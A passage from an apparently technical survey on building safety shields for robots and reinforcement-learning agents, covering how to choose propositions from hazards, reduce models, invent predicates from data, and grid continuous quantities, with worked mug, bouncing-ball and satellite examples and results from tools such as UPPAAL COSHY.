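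A program can then solve the shield's game without visiting states one by one. It stores the winning region as a formula over the state bits and updates that formula with each round of deletions. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* notes that this symbolic method gives up the guarantee of linear time. In the paper's experiments, a method that listed states explicitly did well when the LTL formula was small, but the symbolic method performed best overall.

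How much a decision diagram saves depends on the formula and the order of its tests. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to be near any of ten objects while that object is hot. The formula for the danger is "(hot₁ and near₁) or (hot₂ and near₂) or ...", with 20 propositions. If the diagram tests the two propositions for each object together, it has 20 test nodes. If it tests all ten *hot* propositions first, the same rule takes 2,046 test nodes, because the diagram must keep track of which objects are hot until it reaches the *near* tests.

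Compressing the transitions also doesn't help with the number of automaton states if the program lists them explicitly. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) notes that MONA uses decision diagrams for the transitions but keeps an explicit set of states. The paper proposes a fully symbolic construction for a restricted class of formulas. But even a fully symbolic method needs enough bits to distinguish the states. The parcel rule needs at least one bit per possible description, which is 1,024 bits for ten describing propositions.

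### How many propositions synthesis tools have handled

Zhu and colleagues also measured how the number of variables affects synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller that satisfies a formula. They took 100 small specifications from earlier work, joined them five at a time and varied the number of variables from about 10 to about 60. Their two programs both started from MONA's automaton, but one listed its transitions explicitly and the other used decision diagrams.

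With few variables, both programs solved nearly every case. The explicit program's success rate dropped sharply at about 30 variables, while the symbolic one could handle more than 40. Above 50, both tended to fail before the game began because MONA could not build the automaton. In the larger cases that succeeded, building the automaton took most of the time.

These figures are from 2017 and count solved cases rather than running time. The formulas describe tasks to complete in a finite run, although the safety version of the method uses MONA in the same way. Each variable came with part of a temporal specification, so formulas with more variables were probably also longer. The results therefore don't establish 50 as a limit on the size of a safety vocabulary. An invariant with 100 propositions still has a two-state automaton, and the step that failed in these experiments would be trivial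 for it. The results are better evidence that it is hard to join many temporal rules into one automaton.

### When every plate has a name

LogicGuard shows that a long vocabulary can still be poor. On 100 simulated household tasks, a planner based on a language model completed 47% on its own and 72% with LogicGuard's rules. These figures measure task completion, not safety, because the rules in these tests came from a second language model that looked for failed and wasteful actions. The system also revised its rules and retried failed tasks up to twice, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

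Gokhale and colleagues found that the most common cause of the remaining failures was that the propositions were not expressive enough. Their example is a task with four plates and four boxes, in which every box must end up with at least one plate. The generated vocabulary treats each plate and each box as distinct, so it has 16 propositions of the form inside(plate, box). The task has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 solutions, and they found that a formula covering all of them was too complex for the language model to write.

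Unlike in the case of the missing *lid_off*, a correct formula exists here, because the 16 propositions distinguish finished arrangements from unfinished ones. The formula can require, for each box, that plate 1, 2, 3 or 4 is inside. This takes 16 mentions of propositions, whereas listing all 24 arrangements, with four placements each, takes 96. With ten plates and ten boxes, the short formula has 100 mentions and the list has more than 3.6 million arrangements. The language model did not find the short formula, and a person would struggle to check the long one.

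Both formulas also depend on the exact set of plates. Adding a fifth plate to the table raises the number of solutions from 24 to 240, and even the compact formula needs a new term for each box. With a proposition *filled*, true of a box that contains any plate, the requirement would need only four mentions and would stay the same for any number of plates.

Gokhale and colleagues chose their propositions by hand in a second test, in which the agent had to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft. They credit this targeted vocabulary with making the rules simpler and more reliable. With LogicGuard, the same kind of planner averaged 35.8 actions instead of 45.5 and succeeded in all five runs instead of four. Five runs is a small sample, and the two tests differ in much more than their propositions, so the comparison cannot show how much the hand-picked vocabulary contributed.

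A coarse proposition like *filled* doesn't specify which plate is in the box. If a cracked plate must stay out of a particular box, the rule needs either propositions that name individual plates again or a property such as *cracked*.

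## Selecting propositions from hazards, models and data

Whether a rule needs the proposition *cracked*, or a separate name for every plate, depends on the dangers it has to catch. A vocabulary built from trial runs, like LogicGuard's, leaves out dangers that never arose in those runs. For safety rules, designers can instead start from the dangers and look for the simplest propositions that distinguish each one from harmless situations.

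### Separating each danger from its nearest harmless variants

This method needs a list of hazards and a list of candidate propositions with a weight for each. The hazards come from a standard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, engineers apply guide words such as "more", "early" and "other than" to each of a machine's functions. For a robot that hands over drinks, "more" could mean a drink hotter than intended, and "early" could mean a gripper that opens before the person has hold of the mug. A proposition's weight can represent the price of its sensor, its error rate or the extra labels it causes. If the candidates are independent and each has a weight of 1, the set with the lowest total weight also has the fewest labels.

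1. For each hazard, write down a dangerous state that is only just dangerous.
2. Change one fact at a time until the state is harmless, and pair each harmless variant with the dangerous state.
3. For each candidate, mark the pairs in which it is true of one state and false of the other.
4. Choose the cheapest set of candidates that leaves no pair without a mark.
5. Write a rule that forbids the labels of the dangerous states.

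Step 4 applies a separation test. Two states have different labels if they differ in at least one proposition, so one mark per pair is enough. A pair with no mark is indistinguishable, and the designer needs another candidate proposition.

In the mug example, the dangerous state has the arm holding an open mug of hot tea one cell from the person. Four single changes make it harmless:

| Candidate | Gripper empty instead | Person two cells away instead | Tea cold instead | Lid on instead |
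|---|---|---|---|---|
| *holding* | separates | | | |
| *near* | | separates | | |
| *hot* | | | separates | |
| *lid_off* | | | | separates |
| *within_two* | | | | |
| *red* | | | | |
| *steam_visible* | | | separates | separates |

Without the last row, every pair has exactly one mark, so the vocabulary needs all four original propositions. Neither the colour of the mug nor *within_two* separates any of the pairs, because repainting the mug never makes the state harmless, and *within_two* is true at both one cell and two. The designer wrote down only four pairs, but the four propositions separate all 169 × 4,831 = 816,439 pairs of a dangerous and a harmless state in the model.

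Step 4 is a set-cover problem from computer science, in which the goal is to find the sets with the lowest total weight that together include every item on a list. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but a greedy method usually does well. It repeatedly picks the candidate with the lowest weight per newly separated pair. If every candidate has a weight of 1, it picks *steam_visible* first, then *holding* and *near*.

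The greedy method can select more propositions than necessary. Suppose there are six pairs, and candidate P separates pairs 1 to 4, Q separates 1, 2 and 5, and R separates 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with P and then has to add both Q and R, although Q and R alone separate all six pairs. With m pairs, it selects at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of propositions, which is about 6.3 times for 200 pairs. For a few dozen candidates, an exact solver can usually find the minimum.

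The result also depends on how similar the two states in each pair are. Suppose the designer had written the dangerous state with the person in the robot's own cell. A proposition *same_cell* would then separate it from the harmless variant two cells away, and the method would choose it if its assigned cost were lower than that of *near*. The resulting rule would catch the 25 states in which the person and robot share a cell and miss the other 144 dangerous states. Designers who have a model can check for this by looking for labels that cover both dangerous and harmless states, then adding a pair from each such label to the list and solving again.

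When a danger depends on the past, as with the kettle, the designer pairs two histories. A candidate proposition separates them if its truth value differs between them at some moment and a finite automaton can remember the difference. Checking the pairs cannot reveal a hazard that the analysis left out.

### What "steam_visible" assumes

If steam is visible exactly when the liquid is hot and the lid is off, *steam_visible* can replace both *hot* and *lid_off*. This reduces the vocabulary from four propositions to three and the number of labels from 16 to 8. The label {holding, near, steam_visible} still covers exactly the 169 dangerous states.

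"Exactly when" is a strong assumption about a sensor. Tea at 60 °C can scald while giving off little visible steam in a warm kitchen, and the arm can block the camera's view of the mug. In either case, the robot gets the same label as for a cold drink, so the rule misses the danger. A kettle steaming behind a glass of cold water causes the opposite error, and the rule blocks actions that are safe.

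Sensors also fail in ways the robot can detect, and a cautious designer then treats the affected proposition as true. If the thermometer behind *hot* fails, the rule forbids 338 states, but the robot can still deliver closed mugs. If the camera behind *steam_visible* fails, the rule forbids 676, and the robot can't bring the person anything.

The smaller vocabulary also makes the shield more restrictive if the designer builds the shield's abstract states from the labels. When the robot holds a closed mug, the eight labels no longer indicate whether the drink is hot. The shield must therefore stop the robot from taking the lid off any mug it holds, because steam might appear and the person might be close. The 16-label version allows this action for cold drinks, so the smaller vocabulary blocks a harmless action in 625 full states. As with *within_two*, the difference disappears if the abstraction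 keeps all 5,000 states separate.

### Keeping the variables that can affect the rule

A model of the robot usually contains far more than a shield needs. Relevance reduction takes the model and the safety rule and removes every variable that cannot influence whether the robot breaks the rule:

1. Keep the variables that determine the rule's propositions. In the mug example, these are the two positions, the gripper, the contents and the lid.
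2. Add any variable that affects how a kept variable can change, or which actions the robot can take.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing, then delete the rest.

Suppose the full mug model also records two mug colours, ten battery levels and whether each of six orders is still open. It then has 5,000 × 2 × 10 × 2⁶ = 6.4 million states. The colour can be dropped because it affects nothing. The battery level can also be dropped if the robot moves and grips equally well at every charge level. If a low battery disables the arm, the battery level has to stay, and the model has 50,000 states after the colour and orders are removed.

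The open orders need more thought because they influence where the robot goes. They do so through the program that picks its actions, but a shield has to work for any such program, so the game already lets the robot make any move. The orders might also influence the person, who may walk towards the robot when a drink is due. This makes no difference under the absolute guarantee, because the model lets the person take any step. But if the designer assigns probabilities to the person's steps, deleting the orders could make those probabilities wrong.

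*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to make probabilistic shields practical. One controlled agent moves along the edges of a graph among uncontrolled agents. Edges can carry tokens that earn a reward, such as passengers for a taxi to collect. A planner that maximises reward has to track which tokens remain, and with |E| edges there can be 2^|E| combinations. Collision risk depends only on where the agents are and whose turn it is, so the safety model leaves the tokens out.

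A 5 by 5 grid with moves in four directions has 80 directed edges. With one other agent, the safety model has 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 states, and tokens on every edge could multiply that by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. Jansen and colleagues report safety models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones in their experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man and with warehouse robots. Omitting 34 tokens is enough to produce such a reduction, because 2³⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

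Deleting the tokens loses no safety information, but a second simplification in the same work is approximate. The team divided the graph into zones relative to each agent, such as near or far and north or south, to learn how the other agents behave. They assumed that an agent reacts the same way wherever the controlled agent is within a zone. If a person steps aside only when the robot is one cell away, but the "near" zone extends to two cells, the shield computes its risks from an average of two different reactions.

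In current practice, engineers still do much of this reduction by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library from June 2026 that takes as input a model containing only the features relevant to the safety rule. The user writes this model and a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the model and drops everything else. According to the paper, building the model can take considerable effort. The library lists states one by one, so it can handle only small models, and a large robot model must be reduced first.

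The tool automatically generates the model for grid environments in a companion library, MiniGridSafe, and needs no translation function for them. Both published tests used such grids. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. The tests compare training with and without a shield but do not compare different reduced models, so they cannot show how much a poor choice of features would worsen the results.

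An engineer who reduces a model by hand can easily delete a variable that matters indirectly. The mug rule does not mention the floor, but on a wet floor the robot might slide two cells instead of one. If the engineer drops *wet*, the shield will permit a roll that ends next to the person. The conditions for merging states in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* prevent this mistake by keeping wet and dry states separate, because the same roll has different outcomes in each.

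### Choosing predicates that speed up planning

Relevance reduction removes variables but does not suggest new propositions. Predicate invention methods can suggest them by deriving a set of predicates from recorded robot runs. These methods are designed to make planning faster.

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, start with 50 to 200 near-optimal demonstrations and a few predicates that are sufficient to state the robot's goals. Their planner works on two levels. It first searches for a plan in terms of predicates, using a list of preconditions and effects for each action, and then looks for motions that carry the plan out. If the predicates omit something important, the planner wastes time on plans that no motion can achieve. The procedure looks for a set that avoids this:

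1. Generate 200 candidates from a grammar, simplest first. A candidate may compare one feature of an object with a constant, negate another predicate, or apply "for all" to it.
2. Discard any candidate that agrees with an earlier one on every state in the demonstrations.
3. Start with the goal predicates and try adding each remaining candidate in turn. For each resulting set, learn the actions' preconditions and effects from the demonstrations and estimate the planning time.
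4. Keep the candidate that lowers the estimate most, and repeat until no candidate lowers it.

This is hill climbing, a search that always takes the best single step available. Measuring the real planning time would mean training several neural networks for every set, so the method estimates it from the demonstrations. If a plan's length differs from the demonstration's by d actions, the estimated chance that it works is (1 − ε) × ε^d, with ε = 0.00001. The reasoning is that a good demonstrator would have used a shorter plan if one worked, while a planner would take a long time to reach a much longer one. The time estimate counts the search steps and adds a fixed 1,000 for looking for motions. If no plan seems to work, the penalty is 100,000. Complex predicates add a very small penalty.

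In one block-stacking task, the robot has to put block 2 on block 3 and block 1 on block 2, while block 4 sits on top of block 2. The search adds three predicates, which the team named after their apparent meaning:

| Predicates | Plan that the search proposes | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| *On*, *OnTable* | stack block 2, stack block 1 | the robot has not picked up either block |
| with *Holding* | pick up each block before stacking it | block 4 is in the way |
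| with *NothingAbove* | pick up block 4 first | the robot then tries to pick up block 2 with its hand full |
| with *HandEmpty* | put block 4 down before continuing | it succeeds |

The first plan has two actions, but the task needs six, so the plan's estimated chance of working is about 10⁻²⁰. Predicates that rule out this plan score higher.

Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, on tasks that were harder than those in the demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within ten seconds:

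| Environment | Goal predicates only | With invented predicates | With hand-designed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks along a line | 39.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Block stacking | 3.2 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Painting | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Tools | 0.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

The invented predicates did about as well as the hand-designed ones, but learning was much slower. For block stacking, it took nearly three hours, compared with under two minutes when a person supplied the predicates.

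The choice of score strongly affects the vocabulary. The same study also tested a score that rewards predicates for predicting the next abstract state correctly. Planning with the resulting predicates solved only 19% of the block-stacking tasks. The search had stopped at the goal predicates and *Holding*, which already predicted every recorded transition, but the planner also needed *HandEmpty* and *NothingAbove* to avoid useless plans. A shield relies more on correct predictions than on fast search, so a score that fails for planning could suit a shield better.

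### Images, failed attempts and language models

In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had the robot explore a simulated environment instead of learning from demonstrations. The robot tries out its own plans and records which skills succeed and which fail. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, generates candidate predicates as short pieces of Python code. The code can read sensor values or query the model about the current image, such as whether the jug is inside the coffee machine.

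The planning-time score is of little use until the robot has found enough successful plans, so the team introduced another score for the early stage. A set of predicates scores well if the preconditions learned from those predicates allow a skill where it has succeeded and rule it out where it has failed. The score also slightly favors smaller sets. Later the method switches to the planning-time score, which comes from Silver and colleagues.

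Liang and colleagues report near-perfect solve rates across five simulated environments. In one run in the coffee-making environment, failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds, with 9 predicates chosen from 46 candidates. However, the vision-language model could not reliably detect whether a jug was full, so the team had to supply that predicate themselves. In another environment, the model proposed *wood* and *metal* to distinguish light blocks from heavy ones but could not recognise the materials. Black and white blocks did not work either, so the team finally coloured them green and red. Even a perfectly defined predicate is no use in a safety rule if the sensor gets it wrong, so the selection has to account for how reliably the robot can read each candidate.

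*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) describes the closest counterpart to the separation test. Its system starts with no predicates. It looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill where the learned model predicts that both will succeed, then prompts GPT-5 for a predicate that might distinguish them. A similar check finds successes and failures whose effects look the same. The system keeps a suggested predicate only if it scores well enough on all recorded attempts. It also plans further attempts so that the data contain both successes and failures.

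Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved every such pair, the learned model's predictions of where each skill succeeds match all recorded attempts. The theorem covers only what the robot has tried. Another result, on convergence as the robot gathers more data, assumes that every predicate's truth value is read correctly.

The team tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy tasks, 20 hard ones and 10 impossible ones. It solved 74% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, compared with 81% and 58.1% for an expert's model. When GPT-5 invented predicates in batches from all the images, without looking for contrasting pairs, the figures fell to 23.3% and 1.7%, so the pairs seem to matter a great deal. A model learned with the simulator's own predicates, which describe every simulated state without ambiguity, solved only 22% of the hard tasks, although its results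 varied widely between runs.

The impossible tasks are the most relevant to safety, because a planner that accepts one has predicted an outcome that cannot happen. In simulation, SkillWrapper recognised all of them. A version that explored at random did too, but it solved only 4% of the easy tasks, and a model that rarely finds a plan will also reject impossible tasks. On a physical arm, SkillWrapper recognised about two thirds of the impossible tasks, while the expert's model recognised fewer than half. These percentages come from five impossible tasks and three runs.

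*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) again uses demonstrations but changes how the system learns to recognise a predicate. In its method, UniPred, a language model proposes which actions make a predicate true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged. These proposals are used to train a neural network to detect from images or other data whether the predicate holds. If the network fits the data badly, the language model receives that result and revises its proposal. Hill climbing with a planning-based score then selects the final set of predicates.

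The selection step handles predicates separately if they are derived from other predicates. For example, a robot may wipe a table only when no toys are left on it, but picking up a toy clears the table only if that toy is the last one. UniPred therefore predicts where each toy is and derives "no toys on the table" from those positions. Wang and colleagues used five simulated and two physical settings, and report success rates two to four times those of methods that rely on foundation models alone, and learning three to four times as fast as methods that rely on data alone.

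### Why a planning score can miss a danger

None of these results measures safety, and there are reasons to doubt that choosing propositions by planning score would produce a good safety vocabulary. Most obviously, dangerous events may be missing from the data. If a hazard arises in one run out of 1,000, a set of 200 demonstrations has an 82% chance of not containing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs, and more if the demonstrators are careful.

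Missing data affects even the list of candidates. Silver and colleagues' grammar takes its constants from the range of values in the demonstrations. If every recorded drink was between 5 and 25 °C, the first temperature thresholds are 15, 10 and 20 °C. No later threshold exceeds 25 °C, so one at 60 °C never becomes a candidate. A designer could add *hot* by hand, but it would be false in every recorded state. The procedure would then discard it if an earlier candidate was also always false. Otherwise, the small complexity penalty would exclude it because it would not improve any plan.

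Predicates that help the planner may also be irrelevant to safety. In the simplest environment, the method invented a predicate for "this block is not on any target", which stops the planner from moving blocks that are already in place. Including it in a safety automaton would add a proposition for every block without helping to express a safety rule.

A planning score can, however, reflect safety when the demonstrations include an extra action taken for safety. Suppose the demonstrator always grasps the mug, fits the lid and then hands the mug over. Without a predicate for the lid, the planner proposes only the grasp and the handover. That plan is one action shorter than the demonstration, so its estimated chance of working is only about 0.00001. Adding a predicate for the lid corrects the estimate, so hill climbing would probably select that predicate.

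The trace disappears if the safe option takes no extra action, for example when the route around the person has as many steps as the route past them. The trace can also be too complicated for the grammar. If the demonstrator fits lids only on hot drinks, the condition for a handover is "cold or closed", which the grammar can't express because it has no "or".

VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper also include failures in the score, so the robot no longer learns only from careful demonstrations. This partly answers the objection, but a failure there means that a skill did not do what it was meant to do. If a robot hands over an open mug of hot tea, the skill has succeeded, and the score counts the attempt in favour of doing it again despite the risk of scalding.

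A designer would therefore have to label attempts as dangerous or harmless, using a source outside the current vocabulary, such as a human judge or a detailed physical simulation. With these labels, SkillWrapper's search for contrasting pairs would become a separation test on data.

Rare dangers would still have little effect on which propositions are selected. VisualPredicator's early score averages over all attempts, so one dangerous attempt in 1,000 changes the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which the preference for fewer predicates might cancel out. SkillWrapper tolerates a small share of misclassified attempts and discards small groups of unusual effects as noise. That makes sense when a vision model sometimes misreads an image, but a rare accident can look like a misreading. Set cover does not average over attempts, so a single unseparated pair rules out a vocabulary.

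People moving around the robot create another difficulty. UniPred's training penalises a predicate that changes during an action that should not affect it. If a person walks up while the robot grasps a mug, *near* becomes true although grasping has no effect on distance, so the training would penalise the network for the correct reading. Silver and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also assume that an action always has the same outcome in the same state. That assumption is unsuitable for a mug shield, whose purpose is to handle what the person might do.

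Designers could still combine the two approaches. The hill-climbing search of Silver and colleagues starts from the goal predicates and only adds to them. If a designer includes the predicates from the hazard analysis in that starting set, the search can use the planning score to add *HandEmpty* or *NothingAbove* but can never remove *hot*.

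## How finely to divide distance, speed and other continuous quantities

After adding *hot* and *near* to the vocabulary, the designer has to give each a threshold, such as 60 °C or 1 m. These thresholds determine which states the rule forbids. A shield also has to predict when the robot could cross a threshold, so the designer divides temperature, distance and speed into finitely many ranges. These can be narrower than the ranges the thresholds define, like the one-litre steps in the water tank example.

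### From positions to cells to a game

The usual abstraction for continuous quantities is a grid. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, build a shield on one as follows:

1. Divide the range of every quantity into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. Keep only the cells that lie entirely inside the safe region.
3. For each cell and action, list every cell that the system could be in one control step later, starting from any point of the first cell. (A control step is the time between two decisions.)
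4. Solve the safety game by repeated deletion, as in the mug example, with the cells as abstract states.

Step 2 removes a cell even if only one point in it is unsafe. The shield bases its decision on the cell alone, so allowing the robot into the cell would also allow it to be at the unsafe point.

Designers can avoid some of this loss by placing cell edges along the thresholds. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) does this, so every cell has exactly one label. But square cells cannot follow a curved boundary. Suppose *near* means within 1 m, and a person stands in the middle of a room at a point where four cells meet. The circle around the person covers 3.14 m². With 0.5 m cells, the shield has to exclude 16 cells, or 4 m², which is 27% more than the circle. With 0.1 m cells, it has to exclude 344 cells, or 3.44 m², and the excess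 falls to 9.5%.

### How fast the number of cells grows

A room of 4 m by 4 m has 64 cells of 0.5 m or 1,600 cells of 0.1 m. The shield for the mug also needs the person's position, and each further quantity multiplies the total:

| Quantities in the grid | 0.5 m cells | 0.25 m cells | 0.1 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot's position | 64 | 256 | 1,600 |
| positions of robot and person | 4,096 | 65,536 | 2,560,000 |
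| both positions, and the robot's speed along each axis in ten ranges | 409,600 | 6,553,600 | 256,000,000 |

Halving the cell width in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. The two positions together have four dimensions, so each halving gives the grid 16 times as many cells.

Brorholt and colleagues' main test case has only two dimensions, the height and speed of a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball. A hit works only when the ball is above 4 m. The ball loses a random 3 to 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the player fails if the ball comes to rest. Halving the cell width from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the number of cells from 900,000 to 3.6 million and the time to compute the shield from about 2 minutes to 19.

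A coarse grid can also fail altogether. In another of their tests, a car has to follow a second car closely without hitting it, and the grid covers the distance between them and both speeds. With about 190,000 cells, even the starting state was classified as unsafe. Halving the cell width produced a usable shield but required about 1.5 million cells.

With six dimensions, even a large grid is coarse. Reed and Lahijanian built one for a simulated satellite, covering its power, wheel speeds, rotation and pointing error. Its 51,450 states amount to about six ranges per quantity, and halving every range would give 3.3 million. Computing the transitions, which the method estimates from recorded data with bounds on the error, took 17 hours. With a shield for the rule "remain safe for the next two steps", each a minute long, all 1,000 test satellites survived ten orbits, compared with none without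 the shield. For the rule "always remain safe", the method found no safe action anywhere. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the choice of quantities caused this, because the normalised wheel speeds leave out which way each wheel turns, and a finer grid would not restore that information.

### Cell width and the control step

The width of the needlessly blocked margin depends on the cells and the control step together. Suppose a robot drives towards a staircase whose edge lies on a cell boundary. Once it starts braking, the robot rolls 0.2 m in the first control step and 0.1 m in the second, then stops. It must therefore start braking at least 0.3 m from the edge.

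On a grid of 0.5 m cells, the shield makes the robot brake 1 m from the edge. If the robot starts in the second cell from the edge, it might be in the first cell after one step. The abstraction does not record where in that cell the robot is, so the next 0.1 m might take it over the edge. Only the third cell, which begins at 1 m, is far enough away. In effect, the abstraction rounds the distance travelled in each step up to a whole number of cells.

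Shorter control steps make this worse if the cells stay the same. Suppose the robot covers the same 0.3 m in four steps of half the length, rolling 0.11, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04 m:

| Cell width | Braking distance required, two steps | Braking distance required, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |

Rounding at each control step adds less than one cell width to the margin, so braking over n steps adds less than n widths. If the edge lies inside a cell, step 2 of the construction adds at most one more width. A longer control step reduces the total rounding because braking takes fewer steps, but it also makes the robot react later. A designer who shortens the control step should therefore narrow the cells as well.

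### Simulation in place of exact reachability

The hardest part of the construction is listing the cells that an action can reach, because each cell contains infinitely many starting points. For systems that combine nonlinear motion with sudden changes, no algorithm can always give the exact answer. UPPAAL COSHY, a tool from August 2025, uses simulation instead. It belongs to Uppaal, a program for modelling and checking timed systems. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, describe how it treats each cell:

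1. Place n evenly spaced points along every dimension of the cell, which gives n² points in two dimensions.
2. From each point, simulate each action until the controller's next decision, and repeat this m times if the outcome is random.
3. Record every cell in which a simulation ends as reachable.

The user supplies the model, the safety rule, and the range and number of intervals for each quantity. The range matters as well as the resolution. In the ball example, the tool can treat leaving the grid as safe or unsafe. If leaving is unsafe, the shield also forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

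Simulation can miss a transition, and the shield may then permit an action that leads to a violation, so the guarantee is only statistical. After the tool computed a shield for the ball and a controller learned to play under it, none of 10,000 simulated runs failed. With 99% confidence, the chance of failure is therefore at most 0.053% per two-minute run. For a robot working an eight-hour shift, this bound would allow a failure risk of about 12% per shift, if each two minutes counts as an independent run.

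In the 2023 study, two points per dimension on the grid with 900,000 cells gave a shield that failed in testing. With four points, a player choosing at random from the permitted actions had no failures in a million runs. A random player is a harder test than a trained one, which may have learned to avoid danger.

A more careful alternative computes a set that certainly contains every reachable state. On the grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours instead of 19 minutes, but the resulting shield was safe by construction. On the coarser grid, this method could not find a shield.

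Too few points can also hide that a grid is too coarse. In a test with a voltage converter, two points per dimension produced a shield on the coarsest grid. With three or four points, the simulations revealed more transitions, and the starting state was classified as unsafe. Yet the first shield had passed its statistical test. Besides counting failures, designers should therefore increase the number of points until the shield stops changing.

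### Storing the shield as a decision tree

A table listing the permitted actions for each of 1.4 million cells is awkward to store on a small robot. But most neighbouring cells permit the same actions, so UPPAAL COSHY includes an algorithm that merges them into larger rectangular regions. It stores the regions as a decision tree, where each node compares one quantity with a number, such as "is the speed below 3?". The tree permits exactly the same actions as the table.

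| Model | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The reductions range from a factor of 7 for the tank to almost 670 for the random walk, in which a player chooses between fast, expensive steps and slow, cheap ones. Part of the reduction for the ball is easy, because half of the cells describe a stopped ball and all of those are unsafe.

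Merging saves memory on the robot but doesn't make the shield faster to compute, because the tool has to solve the game on the full grid first. The converter had a tenth as many cells as the ball but took longer, mainly because its random behaviour required 20 simulations from each point instead of one.

### Choosing coordinates that suit the motion

A different choice of quantities can make a coarse grid sufficient. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* with an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. The object never hits the obstacle, but on a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical positions, the algorithm eventually marks every cell unsafe. It marks a cell next to the obstacle because the object can reach an unsafe cell from some point in it, then marks that cell's neighbours for the same reason,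 and so on. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre instead, the object stays in the same distance range, and the algorithm marks only the obstacle itself unsafe.

For the bouncing ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. A grid of height and speed loses this fact through rounding. A ball that falls from 7 m has about 69 joules per kilogram. With cells 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s wide, the energies inside a single cell differ by about 4 joules per kilogram at a speed of 10 m/s. In the game, the ball could lose that much in one control step of free fall. Replacing height with energy prevents this:

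| Model | Cells in the original grid | Cells after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 |
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 |

The satellite's shield took 10 seconds to compute instead of 2 minutes 41 seconds, and it was also more precise around the central obstacle. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues report 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. In the 2023 study, however, the 19 minutes was for the grid of 3.6 million cells, and the grid of 900,000 took about two minutes. The smaller grid gives a more equal comparison, with a speed-up closer to a factor of 100 than to the reported three orders of magnitude.

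The designer has to understand the motion well enough to find such a quantity, and a plausible choice can fail. When the ball's cells were defined by energy and height instead of energy and speed, every cell became unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height. For the pole on a cart, the team knew of no suitable constant, so they ran the game for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundary that emerged, and measured speed relative to that curve. This reduced the number of cells by just over half.

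The designer could replace the positions of the robot and the person in the room with the offset between them. Each component of the offset ranges from −4 to 4 m, so 0.1 m cells give 80 × 80 = 6,400 cells instead of 2,560,000. The offset doesn't show how close the robot is to a wall, so the model must assume that a wall might be blocking its retreat. This matters little for the mug robot, because it can fit the lid or set the mug down wherever it stands.

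### Coarse cells where they suffice

Fine cells matter most near a hazard. Suppose a table covers 1 m² in the middle of the room. A uniform grid of 0.125 m cells needs 960 cells for the rest of the floor. If 0.5 m cells suffice everywhere except in the ring next to the table, the same area needs only 240 cells, 48 coarse and 192 fine.

The difficulty is to find out where coarse cells suffice without computing the whole fine grid first. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, use several layers, and each layer has cells twice as wide and control steps twice as long as the one below it. Lengthening both together limits the rounding described above. With three layers, the algorithm works as follows:

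1. In the coarsest layer, find the cells from which some action avoids the danger for at least one step.
2. Pass the remaining area to the middle layer, compute transitions only there, and look again for cells that can avoid the danger.
3. Pass what still remains to the finest layer, and discard the cells that fail there too.
4. Add the discarded cells to the danger and start again from the coarsest layer. Stop when a round changes nothing.

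The order of the steps affects how much of the area coarse cells can cover. An earlier version of the algorithm solved the whole game in the coarsest layer before moving to the next, so coarse cells survived only if the robot could stay safe among coarse cells alone. In an example with a few obstacles, the coarse cells covered a small part of the area. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) found in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* that switching layers after every step let the coarsest cells cover almost all of it and halved the running time. They also proved that the result covers at least every state that the finest grid alone would classify as safe.

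The second test was a voltage converter with a safe region of 0.4 by 0.4 units. The finest layer divided this region into 640,000 cells and the sixth into 625. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the region. Adding coarser layers eventually stops helping, and in this test the layers from the eighth on contributed no safe cells.

### Thresholds or a numeric margin

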